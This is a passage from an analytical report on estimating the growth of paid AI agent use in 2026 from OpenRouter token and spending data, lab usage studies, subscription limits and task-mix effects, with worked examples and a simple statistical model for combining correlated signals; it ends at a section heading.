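Switching between models causes a further problem. When a customer moves a job from an expensive model to a cheap one, that choice lowers the average price. The formula treats the lower price as a cause of demand, although it is partly a result of demand.

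### What happened when prices fell suddenly

The evidence is better when two models are discounted while a similar one stays at full price, as in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). With both reductions, Luna was 90% cheaper than before for most of the period, and Terra was 60% cheaper. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price.

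Average daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.1-fold for Sol compared with the weeks before. If we divide Luna's and Terra's growth by Sol's, the elasticity is about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. These elasticities are for single models, and customers can switch between models much more easily than they can increase their total use.

OpenRouter reports that Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and that about three quarters of the gain came from other companies. Those companies could have lost share without any customers switching. Suppose the platform handled 100 tokens before the discount, with 0.7 on Terra and Luna and 92.9 on other companies' models. If the discount brought in 7.7 new tokens for Terra and Luna, their share would rise to 7.8% and the other companies' share would fall to 86.3%, even if nobody had switched. Use of most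 rivals' models rose slightly during the discount, though use of Anthropic's didn't.

Terra and Luna's daily tokens were 38% higher in the six days after the offer than during it. But OpenAI's own price cuts were still in force, so Luna cost 80% less than at its launch.

### Two explanations for flat spending

In OpenRouter's latest four-week comparison, which ran to mid-November, paid tokens rose 39% but spending didn't grow, so the average price per token must have fallen by 28%.

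One explanation is saturation, meaning that customers have automated most of the jobs they are willing to pay for. Kedrosky leans towards this explanation and points out that OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want the newest models, so they would be the last to lose interest. Ramp's data may show a similar slowdown. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts spending growth at 42% in July and 1.5% across August and September. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) cited an index from the data firm Silicon Data in which spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

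The other explanation is that AI got cheaper, so customers get more for the same money. Business speakers at a September conference held by The Information said open models and cheaper releases were helping them limit costs while getting as much or more out of AI (*Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*).

Cheaper supply fits the OpenRouter data better. Token use rose 39% in four weeks, which is a doubling time of 8.4 weeks. That is almost the same as the average since January, so growth in token use hadn't slowed. But the number of tasks could have levelled off while each task used more tokens, and OpenRouter doesn't publish a count of tasks.

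Valuing the tokens of both periods at the same prices would help. In this invented example, neither model changes its price:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, $2 per million | 10 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| Cheap model, $0.20 per million | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Total tokens | 20 trillion | 38 trillion |
| Spending | $22 million | $22 million |
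| Average price per million | $1.10 | $0.58 |

Tokens rise by 90% and the average price falls by 47%, but spending measured at constant prices does not grow. If both models had instead halved their prices and customers had used twice as much of each, spending would also have stayed at $22 million, but the second period's use would have been worth $44 million at the old prices. OpenRouter's dataset of the top 50 models and a record of list prices are enough for a rough version of this calculation. The main missing figure is the share of each model's tokens that is cached.

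Flat spending on OpenRouter may also be specific to OpenRouter. A customer whose bill grows large has a reason to negotiate directly with a model company, and if it does, its spending moves off the platform. Large companies seem to buy differently too. The data firm YipitData found no meaningful change in the prices that enterprise cloud customers paid in the first part of 2026, and those customers were shifting towards expensive models.

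### Four ways to pay

| Tier | What one more token costs the user | Where outsiders can see the use |
|---|---|---|
| Free model | Nothing | OpenRouter's token rankings, but not its paid series |
| Pay per token | The listed price | A router's dashboard, if the request goes through one |
| Flat subscription with limits | Nothing until the limit | Hardly anywhere; card records show only the monthly fee |
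| Enterprise contract | A negotiated price | Company revenue, mixed with everything else |

OpenRouter's paid series also excludes resellers and customers who bring their own API keys, so it misses even some pay-per-token use on the platform.

Subscriptions probably hide the most agent use by individuals. At Sonnet 5's prices, $20 buys about 39 million agentic tokens, or 28 requests of the size that Zhu and colleagues recorded. A developer who makes several requests a day would use those up in a week or two, so a $20 plan is the better deal if its limits are high enough. People who still pay by the token are more likely to be occasional users, companies building products, and subscribers who have hit their limits.

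Companies can change those limits without changing the price of the plan. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it also changed how their use counts against subscriptions in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. If the amount each Luna token counts against the limit fell in proportion to its price, a plan that used to cover 10 million Luna tokens now covers 50 million. Agents could do five times as much work on that plan with no change in revenue, subscriber numbers or any public dashboard.

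Limits can also tighten. *The Subsidy Era* (kamilkrauspe, 2026) lists six changes to prices or capacity by five companies in spring 2026, including a cut of about 97% in the weekly tokens on one Google plan. The source is one person's slides, so the exact figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A tighter subscription limit can make a dashboard rise while real use falls. Suppose a company has 900 subscribers who each use 50 million tokens a month and 100 heavy users who each use a billion, for a total of 145 billion. The company then caps everyone at 300 million. If 30 of the heavy users each buy their other 700 million tokens through OpenRouter and the rest cut back, OpenRouter gains 21 billion tokens a month, while total use falls by about a third, to 96 billion. A more generous limit would have the opposite effect.

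### When the biggest model isn't the biggest earner

In OpenRouter's token ranking for the first week of December 2026, DeepSeek had the top two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth and Google had no model in the top ten. But on 30 November users spent the most on Google's models, which were ahead of Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

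Differences in price can easily produce this result. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models with an input price below $1 per million, and 3.3% to models at $5 or more. If the cheap models averaged 10 cents per million and the expensive ones $5, every 100 million OpenRouter tokens would bring in $8 from the cheap models and $16.50 from the expensive ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, ninth in the December ranking, was free, so its 4.56 trillion tokens added nothing to spending.

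Google's lead is based on one unusual day. Willison noted that two of its new Gemini 4 models were due to double in price on 1 December, so customers had a reason to run large jobs the day before. The doubled price could also keep spending on Google's models high while their use fell. If customers used 40% fewer tokens at twice the price, they would spend 20% more.

The spending ranking is the better one for forecasting revenue. Neither ranking is much help for estimating the number of agents at work, because the token ranking favours cheap models with long histories and the spending ranking favours expensive ones.

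### Employees who get credit for using tokens

In early 2026 some employers encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The best-documented case is Uber. Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics*, a company blog post, reports that Uber had internal leaderboards for heavy AI use and spent its annual AI budget in four months. From June 2026, Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding agent.

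The leaderboards gave Uber's staff a reason to inflate their token use, but Northwood Systems doesn't show how many of the tokens were wasted. It attributes the overspend to employees doing what their managers had asked for, which could include plenty of useful work. The $1,500 monthly cap was also high enough that only very heavy users would have had to cut back. At $0.51 per million tokens, it pays for about 2.9 billion tokens a month, and even with a model four times as expensive, it would pay for more than 700 million.

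A few people competing on a leaderboard can change a company's total token use. Suppose 1,000 employees each use 20 million tokens a day, for a total of 20 billion. After the company publishes a leaderboard, 100 of them leave agents reviewing the same code overnight, which adds 200 million tokens a day for each of them. The company's use doubles without any new users or useful work. When a cap stops the overnight runs, use falls by half, which could look like people giving up on agents.

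Caps and cancellations spread in mid-2026. Dawn Capital's *The AI cost conversation just changed* mentions a start-up founder who was switching off a coding assistant because its cost had grown beyond what the evidence of its value could justify. Dawn Capital is a venture investor and was describing a company it had backed, so this anecdote doesn't show how common such decisions were.

Outsiders rarely learn which companies reward token use, but a company can check for the effect by comparing median use per employee with the average. In the example, the average doubles from 20 to 40 million tokens a day while the median stays at 20 million. The company can also check whether merged pull requests rose along with the tokens.

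## Separating coding from other uses

Comparing tokens with merged pull requests works only for programming. A lawyer whose agent checks contracts doesn't open pull requests, download packages from npm or fill in Stack Overflow's surveys. Her agent's tokens appear on OpenRouter only if the agent's maker buys access to models there. Public data therefore cover software work better than other uses of agents, and a trend in the data may apply only to software.

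Different uses also involve very different amounts of text. In late 2025, programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. A platform's token total can therefore rise or fall just because people start using it for different things.

### How a change of mix can triple a total

Suppose a platform's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day. At first, 100 of these are coding tasks and the rest are customer service. A year later the split is even:

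| | Tokens per task | Tasks before | Tasks after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.1 million | 100 | 500 | 110 million | 550 million |
| Customer service | 100,000 | 900 | 500 | 90 million | 50 million |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **1,000** | **200 million** | **600 million** |

Total tokens triple, although the number of tasks and the tokens needed for each kind of task stay the same. A forecaster who still assumed the first year's average of 200,000 tokens per task would estimate 3,000 tasks a day in the second year, when the actual number is still 1,000.

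A change in the mix of tasks can also hide growth in their number. If the agents later handled 400 coding tasks and 1,600 customer service tasks a day, the number of tasks would double, but the total number of tokens would stay at 600 million.

With figures for each use, a forecaster can separate the causes:

growth in tokens = growth in tasks × mix effect × growth in tokens per task

The mix effect is the average tokens per task, calculated from the new proportions and the old tokens for each use, divided by the old average. In the table this is 600,000 ÷ 200,000 = 3, and the other two factors are 1. If the platform had also grown to 1,500 tasks a day and each coding task used 1.7 million tokens, the average task would use 900,000 tokens, 1.5 times what the new mix alone would give. Total tokens would have grown 1.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 6.75-fold, although tasks grew only 1.5-fold.

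### Old and new categories on OpenRouter

Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than 50% in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues date the 11% figure to early 2025, but OpenRouter had no consistent task labels until May, so the rise probably took only about six months.

Programming was a much smaller share of requests than of tokens. If programming requests were 3.5 times as long as others throughout, their share of requests rose from about 3% to 22%. The token share may itself be too high, because Aubakirova and colleagues excluded prompts that fit no category from most of their analyses. If such prompts made up a fifth of all tokens, programming's share would be 40% rather than 50%.

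Roleplay made up about 52% of tokens on open models, compared with 15 to 20% for programming. Open models handled about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on these models alone was about 17% of the total. Most roleplay is presumably a person typing and waiting for a reply, so a forecaster who treated all growth in open models as growth in agents would have mistakenly included a lot of roleplay.

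OpenRouter changed its categories in 2026. Its *Task classification market share* describes four groups (Code, Data, Agent and General), each with several narrower labels. It gives each label's share of both requests and tokens, which makes it much easier to see when a few long tasks dominate the token count.

Peter Walker of OpenRouter posted that "workflow execution" used the most tokens, well ahead of code generation and content writing, according to Vouched (2026), a company that sells software for detecting agents. Vouched gives no percentages. It describes this category as arbitrary tasks and workflows, including browsing and decision-making by agents.

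Coding may still be the largest use even if "workflow execution" is the top label. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the errors might fit either "workflow execution", which describes how a model works, or "programming", which describes what it works on. Code generation is also only one of the labels in the Code group. If workflow execution had 30% of tokens and three coding labels had 20%, 15% and 10%, workflow execution would be the top label, but coding would be the largest use, with 45%.

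A forecaster should therefore start a new series with the new labels rather than extend the 2025 one. OpenRouter provides only the latest seven days, so somebody has to save the figures every week. The new shares leave out unclassified requests, as many of the old ones did. The documentation also illustrates the format with made-up percentages, which a reader could mistake for results.

### Tool calls, tasks and people

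Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 sample. The next largest categories were business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each with no more than a few percent.

Counting tool calls probably inflates software's share, as the first section explained. If software tasks took 10.8 calls on average, as requests did in Zhu and colleagues' logs, and other tasks took three, software's 50% of calls would represent about 22% of tasks. But the figure of three is a guess, and an agent that researches a market or checks hundreds of invoices could easily make more calls than one fixing a bug.

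OpenAI has published figures for both people and tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people's use of Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities.

| Users active on either product | Share who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
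| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and Enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, the average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as many output tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. On business plans, the ratio was about 10. These figures leave out input tokens, which agents use in much larger amounts, so Codex's share of all tokens was presumably even higher.

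The gap between measuring by person and measuring by token was just as wide within professions. On business plans, Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal worker's output tokens, but 17.6% of the output tokens of all legal workers combined. For engineers, the figures were 26.8% and 88.3%. The first figure in each pair gives every worker equal weight, while heavy users dominate the second. Because the 17.6% mostly reflects a few heavy users, it is a poor measure of the share of legal work that people give to agents.

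Product names don't neatly separate agents from chat either. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. If people took ten turns in ChatGPT for every one in Codex, ChatGPT would account for 78% of the turns that used tools.

### Coding agents that do other work

People also use coding agents for work that isn't coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned it the kind of work that fit best. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with coordinating other agents, made up 56% of sessions. The rest were operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it (17%), planning and exploring (14%), and data analysis and prose (13%).

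Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%.

These are shares of sessions, so people may well have fixed more code in April than in October. If the number of sessions doubled, then for every 100 sessions in October, the number spent fixing code would have risen from 33 to 38. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February alone, so sessions likely grew on that scale.

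The study excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The breakdown therefore doesn't cover what Claude Code does in automated systems, which may be where it uses the most tokens.

Anthropic also inferred people's occupations in about 70% of sessions. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among those outside software. But a lawyer who has Claude Code write a script to find missing clauses counts as a legal user, even though the task is mostly programming. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. This is good evidence that lawyers can direct a coding agent, but little evidence about whether agents can do legal work.

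Johnston and colleagues likewise found that Codex use has grown faster among non-developers than among developers since August 2025. They labelled each user by their most common kind of request in the 30 days before 11 June 2026 and applied that label to earlier months too. A programmer who used Codex mostly to write memos by June would therefore count as a non-developer in every earlier month. If people who had already stopped using Codex got no label, the chart leaves them out, which would make growth look faster than it was, especially for whichever group stopped using Codex at a higher rate.

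The best-known study of general-purpose agents is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Johnston and colleagues summarise it as finding broad use across productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, while Anthropic emphasises that productivity and learning dominated. Both can be true, since people may try an agent on many kinds of task but return to it for only a few.

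The Comet study is a year old, and its users aren't typical consumers because they chose a new browser from an AI company. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools for agents, notes that research on usage has focused on American platforms and that there is little evidence from Chinese ones. It also says that agents that can take actions are concentrated in computer-based work, though people use AI in many fields.

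### Long runs and automatic approval

The laboratories' studies also measure how independently agents work. As the first section mentioned, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled to over 45 minutes, while the median barely changed. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

An extreme percentile can double while typical use hardly changes. In a million turns, the 99.9th percentile is the length of the thousandth-longest turn. If 500 turns last 50 minutes, another 500 last 25 minutes and the rest are short, that percentile is 25 minutes. If people then replace 500 of the short turns with 50-minute ones, the percentile doubles to 50 minutes, but the average turn gets only about 1.5 seconds longer.

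New users can push the figure back down. If they doubled the number of turns by adding only short ones, the 99.9th percentile would be the 2,000th-longest turn, which in this example is short. A milder form of this effect may have helped make the longest turns somewhat shorter in early 2026, when the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests this as one cause, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

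OpenAI instead measures the total time that all of a person's Codex turns run in a day. Among OpenAI's own staff in June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Putting Anthropic's 45 minutes and OpenAI's 71 hours in one series would create a misleading 95-fold rise, because the two figures measure different things.

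Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests estimated at more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

The share of people who make at least one long request can rise just because people send more requests. If every request has the same chance of being a long one, 2.8 times as many requests per person would explain the whole rise in the share requesting one-hour tasks. Explaining the rise for eight-hour tasks would take about 14 times as many, so people probably started giving Codex bigger jobs. The estimates come from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

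Approval settings are another measure of independence. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users can set it to run every action without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but part of the difference may come from which users reach 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have approved more from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate the two explanations.

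Experienced users relied more on automatic approval, but they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

The overall approval rate also depends on the mix of users. If half of all sessions come from new users with a 20% approval rate and half from experienced users with a 40% rate, the overall rate is 30%. If new users' share of sessions rises to three quarters, the overall rate falls to 25%, even if nobody has become more cautious.

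### Forecasting each use separately

1. Choose weights that suit the target quantity: tasks for work handed over, people for adoption and tokens only for computing power.
2. Split each source by use, with categories that stayed the same over the whole period.
3. Convert tokens into tasks with a separate figure for each use, and check whether that figure has changed.
4. Fit a trend to each use and add up the forecasts.

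Fitting separate trends to coding and other uses matters because their total doesn't grow at a steady rate when one grows faster than the other. Suppose coding uses 10 trillion tokens a month and grows 10% a month, while everything else uses 90 trillion and grows 2%. The total initially grows 2.8% a month, and extending that rate for two years gives 194 trillion tokens a month. Extending the two uses separately gives 243 trillion, because coding becomes a larger part of the total. If coding growth slowed instead, a single trend fitted to the years when coding grew quickly would overestimate later use.

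The growth rate for coding may not apply to law, medicine or customer service. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking a contract or a diagnosis may take almost as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic suggests that this difference could make trust in AI agents grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance.

OpenAI's own staff are a counterexample. In January 2026, Codex produced almost none of the AI output of OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams. Its share reached about 20% in early April and 75% within another month, a faster switch than the engineers had made. The median legal employee generated 13 times as many output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT in June as in November.

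But OpenAI held training sessions and set no limits on its staff's use, and most law firms lack OpenAI's expertise and its reasons to promote Codex. The figures also measure which AI product the staff used, not how much of their legal work an agent did. At other organisations, the average legal worker was still at 1.9% in June.

A forecast for law therefore needs its own evidence, such as repeated surveys of law firms or the number of contracts their AI agents review. For customer service, the number of cases AI agents close without passing them to a person would be more useful than the number of tokens. Until such data exist, the range of forecast growth for these fields should be much wider than for coding and include growth both slower and faster than coding's.

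## Combining the signals into one estimate

A forecast for any use of agents has to start from a current growth rate, and the public signals disagree about it. In 2026 they ranged from about 10% a month to more than 50%. A plain average of whatever is available favours the platform that publishes the most charts. A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the target quantity and the dates.
2. Convert every signal to growth per month.
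3. Write down what could make each signal grow faster or slower than the target.
4. Group signals that share a cause of error, and count each group once.
5. Report a range along with the central figure.

The worked example below estimates the growth of paid agent use during 2026, measured by the number of tasks that paying customers worldwide handed to agents each month from January to November. No public source counts these tasks, so every signal needs some correction.

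### Converting to growth per month

The conversion is

growth per month = (end ÷ start)^(1 ÷ months) − 1

EconoTimes reported that OpenRouter's paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold over 45 weeks, or 10.35 months. On average, tokens grew 44% a month (44^(1 ÷ 10.35) = 1.44) and spending grew 22% a month (7.6^(1 ÷ 10.35) = 1.22). Anthropic's revenue rose 12.3-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, an average of 23% a month (12.3^(1 ÷ 12) = 1.23).

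Dividing total growth by the number of months overstates the monthly rate, because growth compounds. OpenRouter's spending grew by 660% over 10.35 months. Dividing gives 64% a month, which would compound to about 167-fold growth, when the actual growth was 7.6-fold. Percentages are also easy to misread as multiples. Claw Times relays a figure of 680% growth in agent calls over a year at AI.cc, a company that resells access to models. That is 7.8 times as many calls, not 6.8, or growth of 19% a month.

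The windows also differ, because more than four months of Anthropic's year fall in 2025, before OpenRouter's window opens. Anthropic's revenue grew 3.6-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, or 24% a month, so the window happens to make little difference here. A different window could easily have changed the result a lot, since revenue grew 35% a month between the first and second quarters and 14% a month between the second and third.

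### Why 22% and 23% are weak confirmation of each other

The figures for spending on OpenRouter and for Anthropic's revenue come from separate companies and give almost the same growth rate. But both measure money, so a price cut on Claude lowers both even if agents do the same work. Anthropic's models also earned the most on OpenRouter for nearly all of 2026, so a good part of the spending there is counted in both figures.

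Neither figure covers agents alone. If agents' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 50% to 80% over the year, its revenue from agents grew 12.3 × 1.6 = 19.7-fold, or 28% a month.

The two sources probably differ on volume as well. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by about 16% a month. In its filing, Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million in one quarter, or roughly 1% a month. If its prices fell that slowly all year, use of its models grew by about 25% a month before accounting for caching, compared with 44% on OpenRouter.

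By the autumn, OpenRouter's growth no longer matched Anthropic's. OpenRouter's spending didn't grow at all in the latest four-week comparison, while Anthropic's growth was still 14% a month in its last reported quarter.

Even estimates of OpenRouter's spending growth differ by source. Tunguz, using an outside tracker, reports that tokens rose 50-fold and spending 21-fold. He doesn't state the period, but over the same 45 weeks, a 21-fold rise would be 34% a month, compared with 22% in OpenRouter's own data. OpenRouter's figure is safer because the company bills the customers.

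### Other signals of volume and spending

Tunguz also gives a longer series from Ramp's card and invoice data. Between January 2025 and November 2026, tokens rose 85-fold and spending 29-fold, equivalent to 22% and 16% a month. The data covers many more ordinary businesses than OpenRouter does, but it includes all of 2025. Tunguz also notes that it misses direct enterprise deals.

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google's API processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, which is growth of 14% a month. In the Silicon Data index that Fortune cited, spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, which implies growth of 10 to 12% a month.

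The fastest growth is in the only series meant to isolate agents. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that agents' tokens on OpenRouter grew about 14-fold from February 2026, which is 55% a month if the figures run to August. But some of this growth comes from relabelled keys, and the rest shares all the problems of OpenRouter's token counts, so this series shouldn't count as a separate signal.

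### Adding a measure of breadth

None of these series measures how many people or projects use agents. OpenRouter's published user counts vary too much to complement its token data. In December 2025 the platform had more than 5 million developers, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. OpenRouter's home page has since listed both "10M+" and "4.2M+" users in different places, so the number may have doubled or fallen.

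The code traces that Robbes's team collected are better because the team repeated the same search on established GitHub projects. The share of those projects with visible agent use rose from 15.85% at the end of October 2025 to 26.46% in early April 2026, a compound growth rate of a little over 10% a month.

This is compatible with spending growth of 22% a month, because total spending is the number of adopters multiplied by spending per adopter. If both grew by 10.5% a month, total spending would grow by about 22% (1.105 × 1.105 ≈ 1.22). To match the growth in OpenRouter's tokens, each adopter would have to use 30% more tokens every month, which is a lot to expect of ordinary users. Cheap models and customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere more likely explain much of that growth.

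Anthropic's accounts seem to give a different split. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier and total revenue grew 12.3-fold, so new customers contributed a factor of only 1.37, or less than 3% a month. But Anthropic may count a whole company as one customer. A bank that extends Claude Code from one team to twenty would then appear in the accounts as an existing customer spending more, while measures of projects or people would count the 19 additional teams as breadth.

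The trace series ends in April, and its growth can't continue at the same rate for long, because at 10.5% a month every established project would be using agents by about May 2027. Amplifying's samples of pull requests showed no clear trend in autumn 2026, so adoption in public code may already have slowed.

### From separate figures to a range

| Group | Growth per month | Main shared error | Plausible growth in paid agent tasks |
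|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | OpenRouter 44%, Ramp 22%, Google's API 14% | Tasks use more text than before | 15 to 22% |
| Money | Anthropic 23%, OpenRouter 22%, Ramp 16%, Silicon Data 11% | Prices fall, and agents are mixed with other uses | 19 to 29% |
| Breadth | Projects with agent traces, 10% | Each adopter counts once, however heavy its use | 10 to 22% |

The last column takes the median in each group and corrects it for the likely error. For tokens, the median is 22% a month. If the tokens used by the average task doubled over a year, they grew 6% a month, so the number of tasks grew 15% a month (1.22 ÷ 1.06 = 1.15). For money, the median is 19% a month. Spending understates the growth in agent work because tasks are getting cheaper and agents account for a rising share of the bill. If these two effects together amount to 8% a month, tasks grew 29% a month (1.19 × 1.08 = 1.29). For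 breadth, the upper figure assumes that each adopter gives agents 10% more tasks every month.

The sizes of these corrections are guesses, but their directions are fairly certain. The money group has one likely error in the opposite direction. Anthropic and OpenRouter may both have taken business from competitors, in which case their growth overstates the market's growth.

The midpoints of the three ranges are 18.5%, 24% and 16%, which average about 20%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that paid agent tasks grew by 20% a month, with an 80% range of 10 to 30%. Over ten months, that is roughly sixfold growth, with a range of 2.6-fold to 14-fold. The range is wide because there is no direct count, but it still rules out some popular readings of the data, including the claim that agents did 44 times as much work in November as in January.

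The 20% growth rate is an average for the year. Anthropic's third-quarter data and the autumn pull requests both suggest that growth had slowed by the end of the year.

### A simple statistical model

The same reasoning fits into two equations. For signal *i* in month *t*,

ln *s*ᵢₜ = ln *u*ₜ + *b*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

*b*ᵢₜ = *b*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *d*ᵢ + *w*ᵢₜ

Here *s* is the published figure and *u* is true agent use. The bias *b* is the gap between them on a log scale, and *e* is noise that lasts only a month, such as the effect of a holiday. Each month the bias changes by a steady drift, *d*, plus a random step, *w*. The units don't matter, because a conversion from tokens to tasks is part of the bias.

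A constant bias doesn't affect a growth estimate. If a platform always carries the same share of agent use, whether 1% or 50%, its volume grows exactly as fast as the total. The error in the estimate depends on how much the bias changes between the first month and the last.

The bias in using OpenRouter's token counts to estimate growth in agent tasks can change greatly over time. If tasks grew sixfold while tokens grew 44-fold, the log bias rose by ln(44 ÷ 6) = 1.99, so tokens overstated the growth in tasks by a factor of 7.3. That could happen if OpenRouter's market share grew 2.8-fold and tokens per task grew 2.6-fold.

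Noise matters less over a long window. If a holiday lowers the final reading by 10%, the estimate of monthly growth falls by about one percentage point over a ten-month window and about five over a two-month window. A longer window does not reduce the error from a steady drift, however. If tokens per task grow 5% a month, a token series overstates the monthly growth in tasks by about five points.

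Software can fit these equations to several series at once, but it can't detect a drift that all of them share. If every signal were a token count, the data would look the same whether every agent began sending histories twice as long or people doubled the number of tasks. We could tell the two apart only with outside information, such as new logs collected the way Zhu and colleagues collected theirs, from the same kinds of developers a year later.

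### Five signals can be worth one and a half

If *n* signals each have an error with standard deviation *σ*, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has standard deviation

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

Take signals that average 20% a month, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

| Signals averaged | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
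| One | 10 points | 0 to 40% |
| Five, independent errors | 4.5 points | 11 to 29% |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 8.2 points | 4 to 36% |
| Fifty, correlation 0.6 | 7.8 points | 5 to 35% |

Averaging five independent signals cuts the width of the range by more than half. If the signals' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it by less than a fifth, about as much as 1.5 independent signals would (5 ÷ 3.4). Another 45 signals of the same kind would hardly help, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

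A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in the errors comes from a common cause. Nobody has measured this correlation for agent signals, but a value that high is plausible because several of them depend on the same models' prices and over-represent programmers. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the 80% range is 9 to 31%, close to the range in the worked example. Treating the same five signals as independent would give an 80% range of 14 to 26%, which would miss the true value far more often than one time in five.

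Grouping also reduces the effect of an error that several series share. Suppose true growth is 20%, and two sources measure it accurately, but OpenRouter's gains from competitors add 15 points to each of three OpenRouter series. A plain average of the five series is 29%. Averaging the OpenRouter series first and counting them as one signal gives 25%, which reduces the error from 9 points to 5.

### Multiplying OpenRouter's volume by 100

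Growth rates don't show how much agent use there is. A crude way to estimate the amount is to scale up from a platform whose volume is public. If OpenRouter carries 1% of the world's tokens, the world total for the week ending 22 November would be 21,000 trillion tokens, or 3,000 trillion a day.

The 1% figure comes from Clark's talk, and SaaStr gives no method for it. If the true share at the time was between 0.5% and 2%, the multiplier was between 50 and 200. The estimate passes at least one rough check for that period. At a 1% share, OpenRouter's 28 trillion tokens a week implied a world total of 400 trillion a day. By Dubach's figures, Google processed 3,200 trillion tokens in May 2026, or 103 trillion a day. That is about a quarter of the world total, which is believable given that Google adds AI summaries to ordinary searches.

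But OpenRouter has probably outgrown the rest of the market since Clark's talk. Dubach puts its growth at about 27-fold a year, compared with 4.6-fold for Google's API and 6.7-fold for all Google's products. OpenRouter was handling about 25 trillion tokens a week in May, according to the investment site I/O Fund, so Clark's 28 trillion probably dates from around then. If the world total grew at the rate of Google's products, about 17% a month, for the next six months, it rose 2.6-fold, to about 7,250 trillion tokens a week in November. That would put OpenRouter's share at 2.9% and the right multiplier at about 35.

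Scaling up agent use is harder because OpenRouter may carry a much larger share of agents' tokens than of everyone else's. If 76% of its tokens still came from agentic keys in November, as EconoTimes reported for October, those keys used 160 trillion tokens a week. Multiplying by 100, which assumes that OpenRouter carries 1% of agents' tokens, gives 16,000 trillion worldwide. But if OpenRouter carried 2.9% of all tokens and agents used only 30% of tokens elsewhere, the world's agents used about 2,270 trillion a week, and the first estimate is about seven times too high.

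To estimate a total safely from one part of it, a forecaster needs to know what share of that total the part made up on the same date. No such share is public for agent tokens.

### How researchers have estimated the whole

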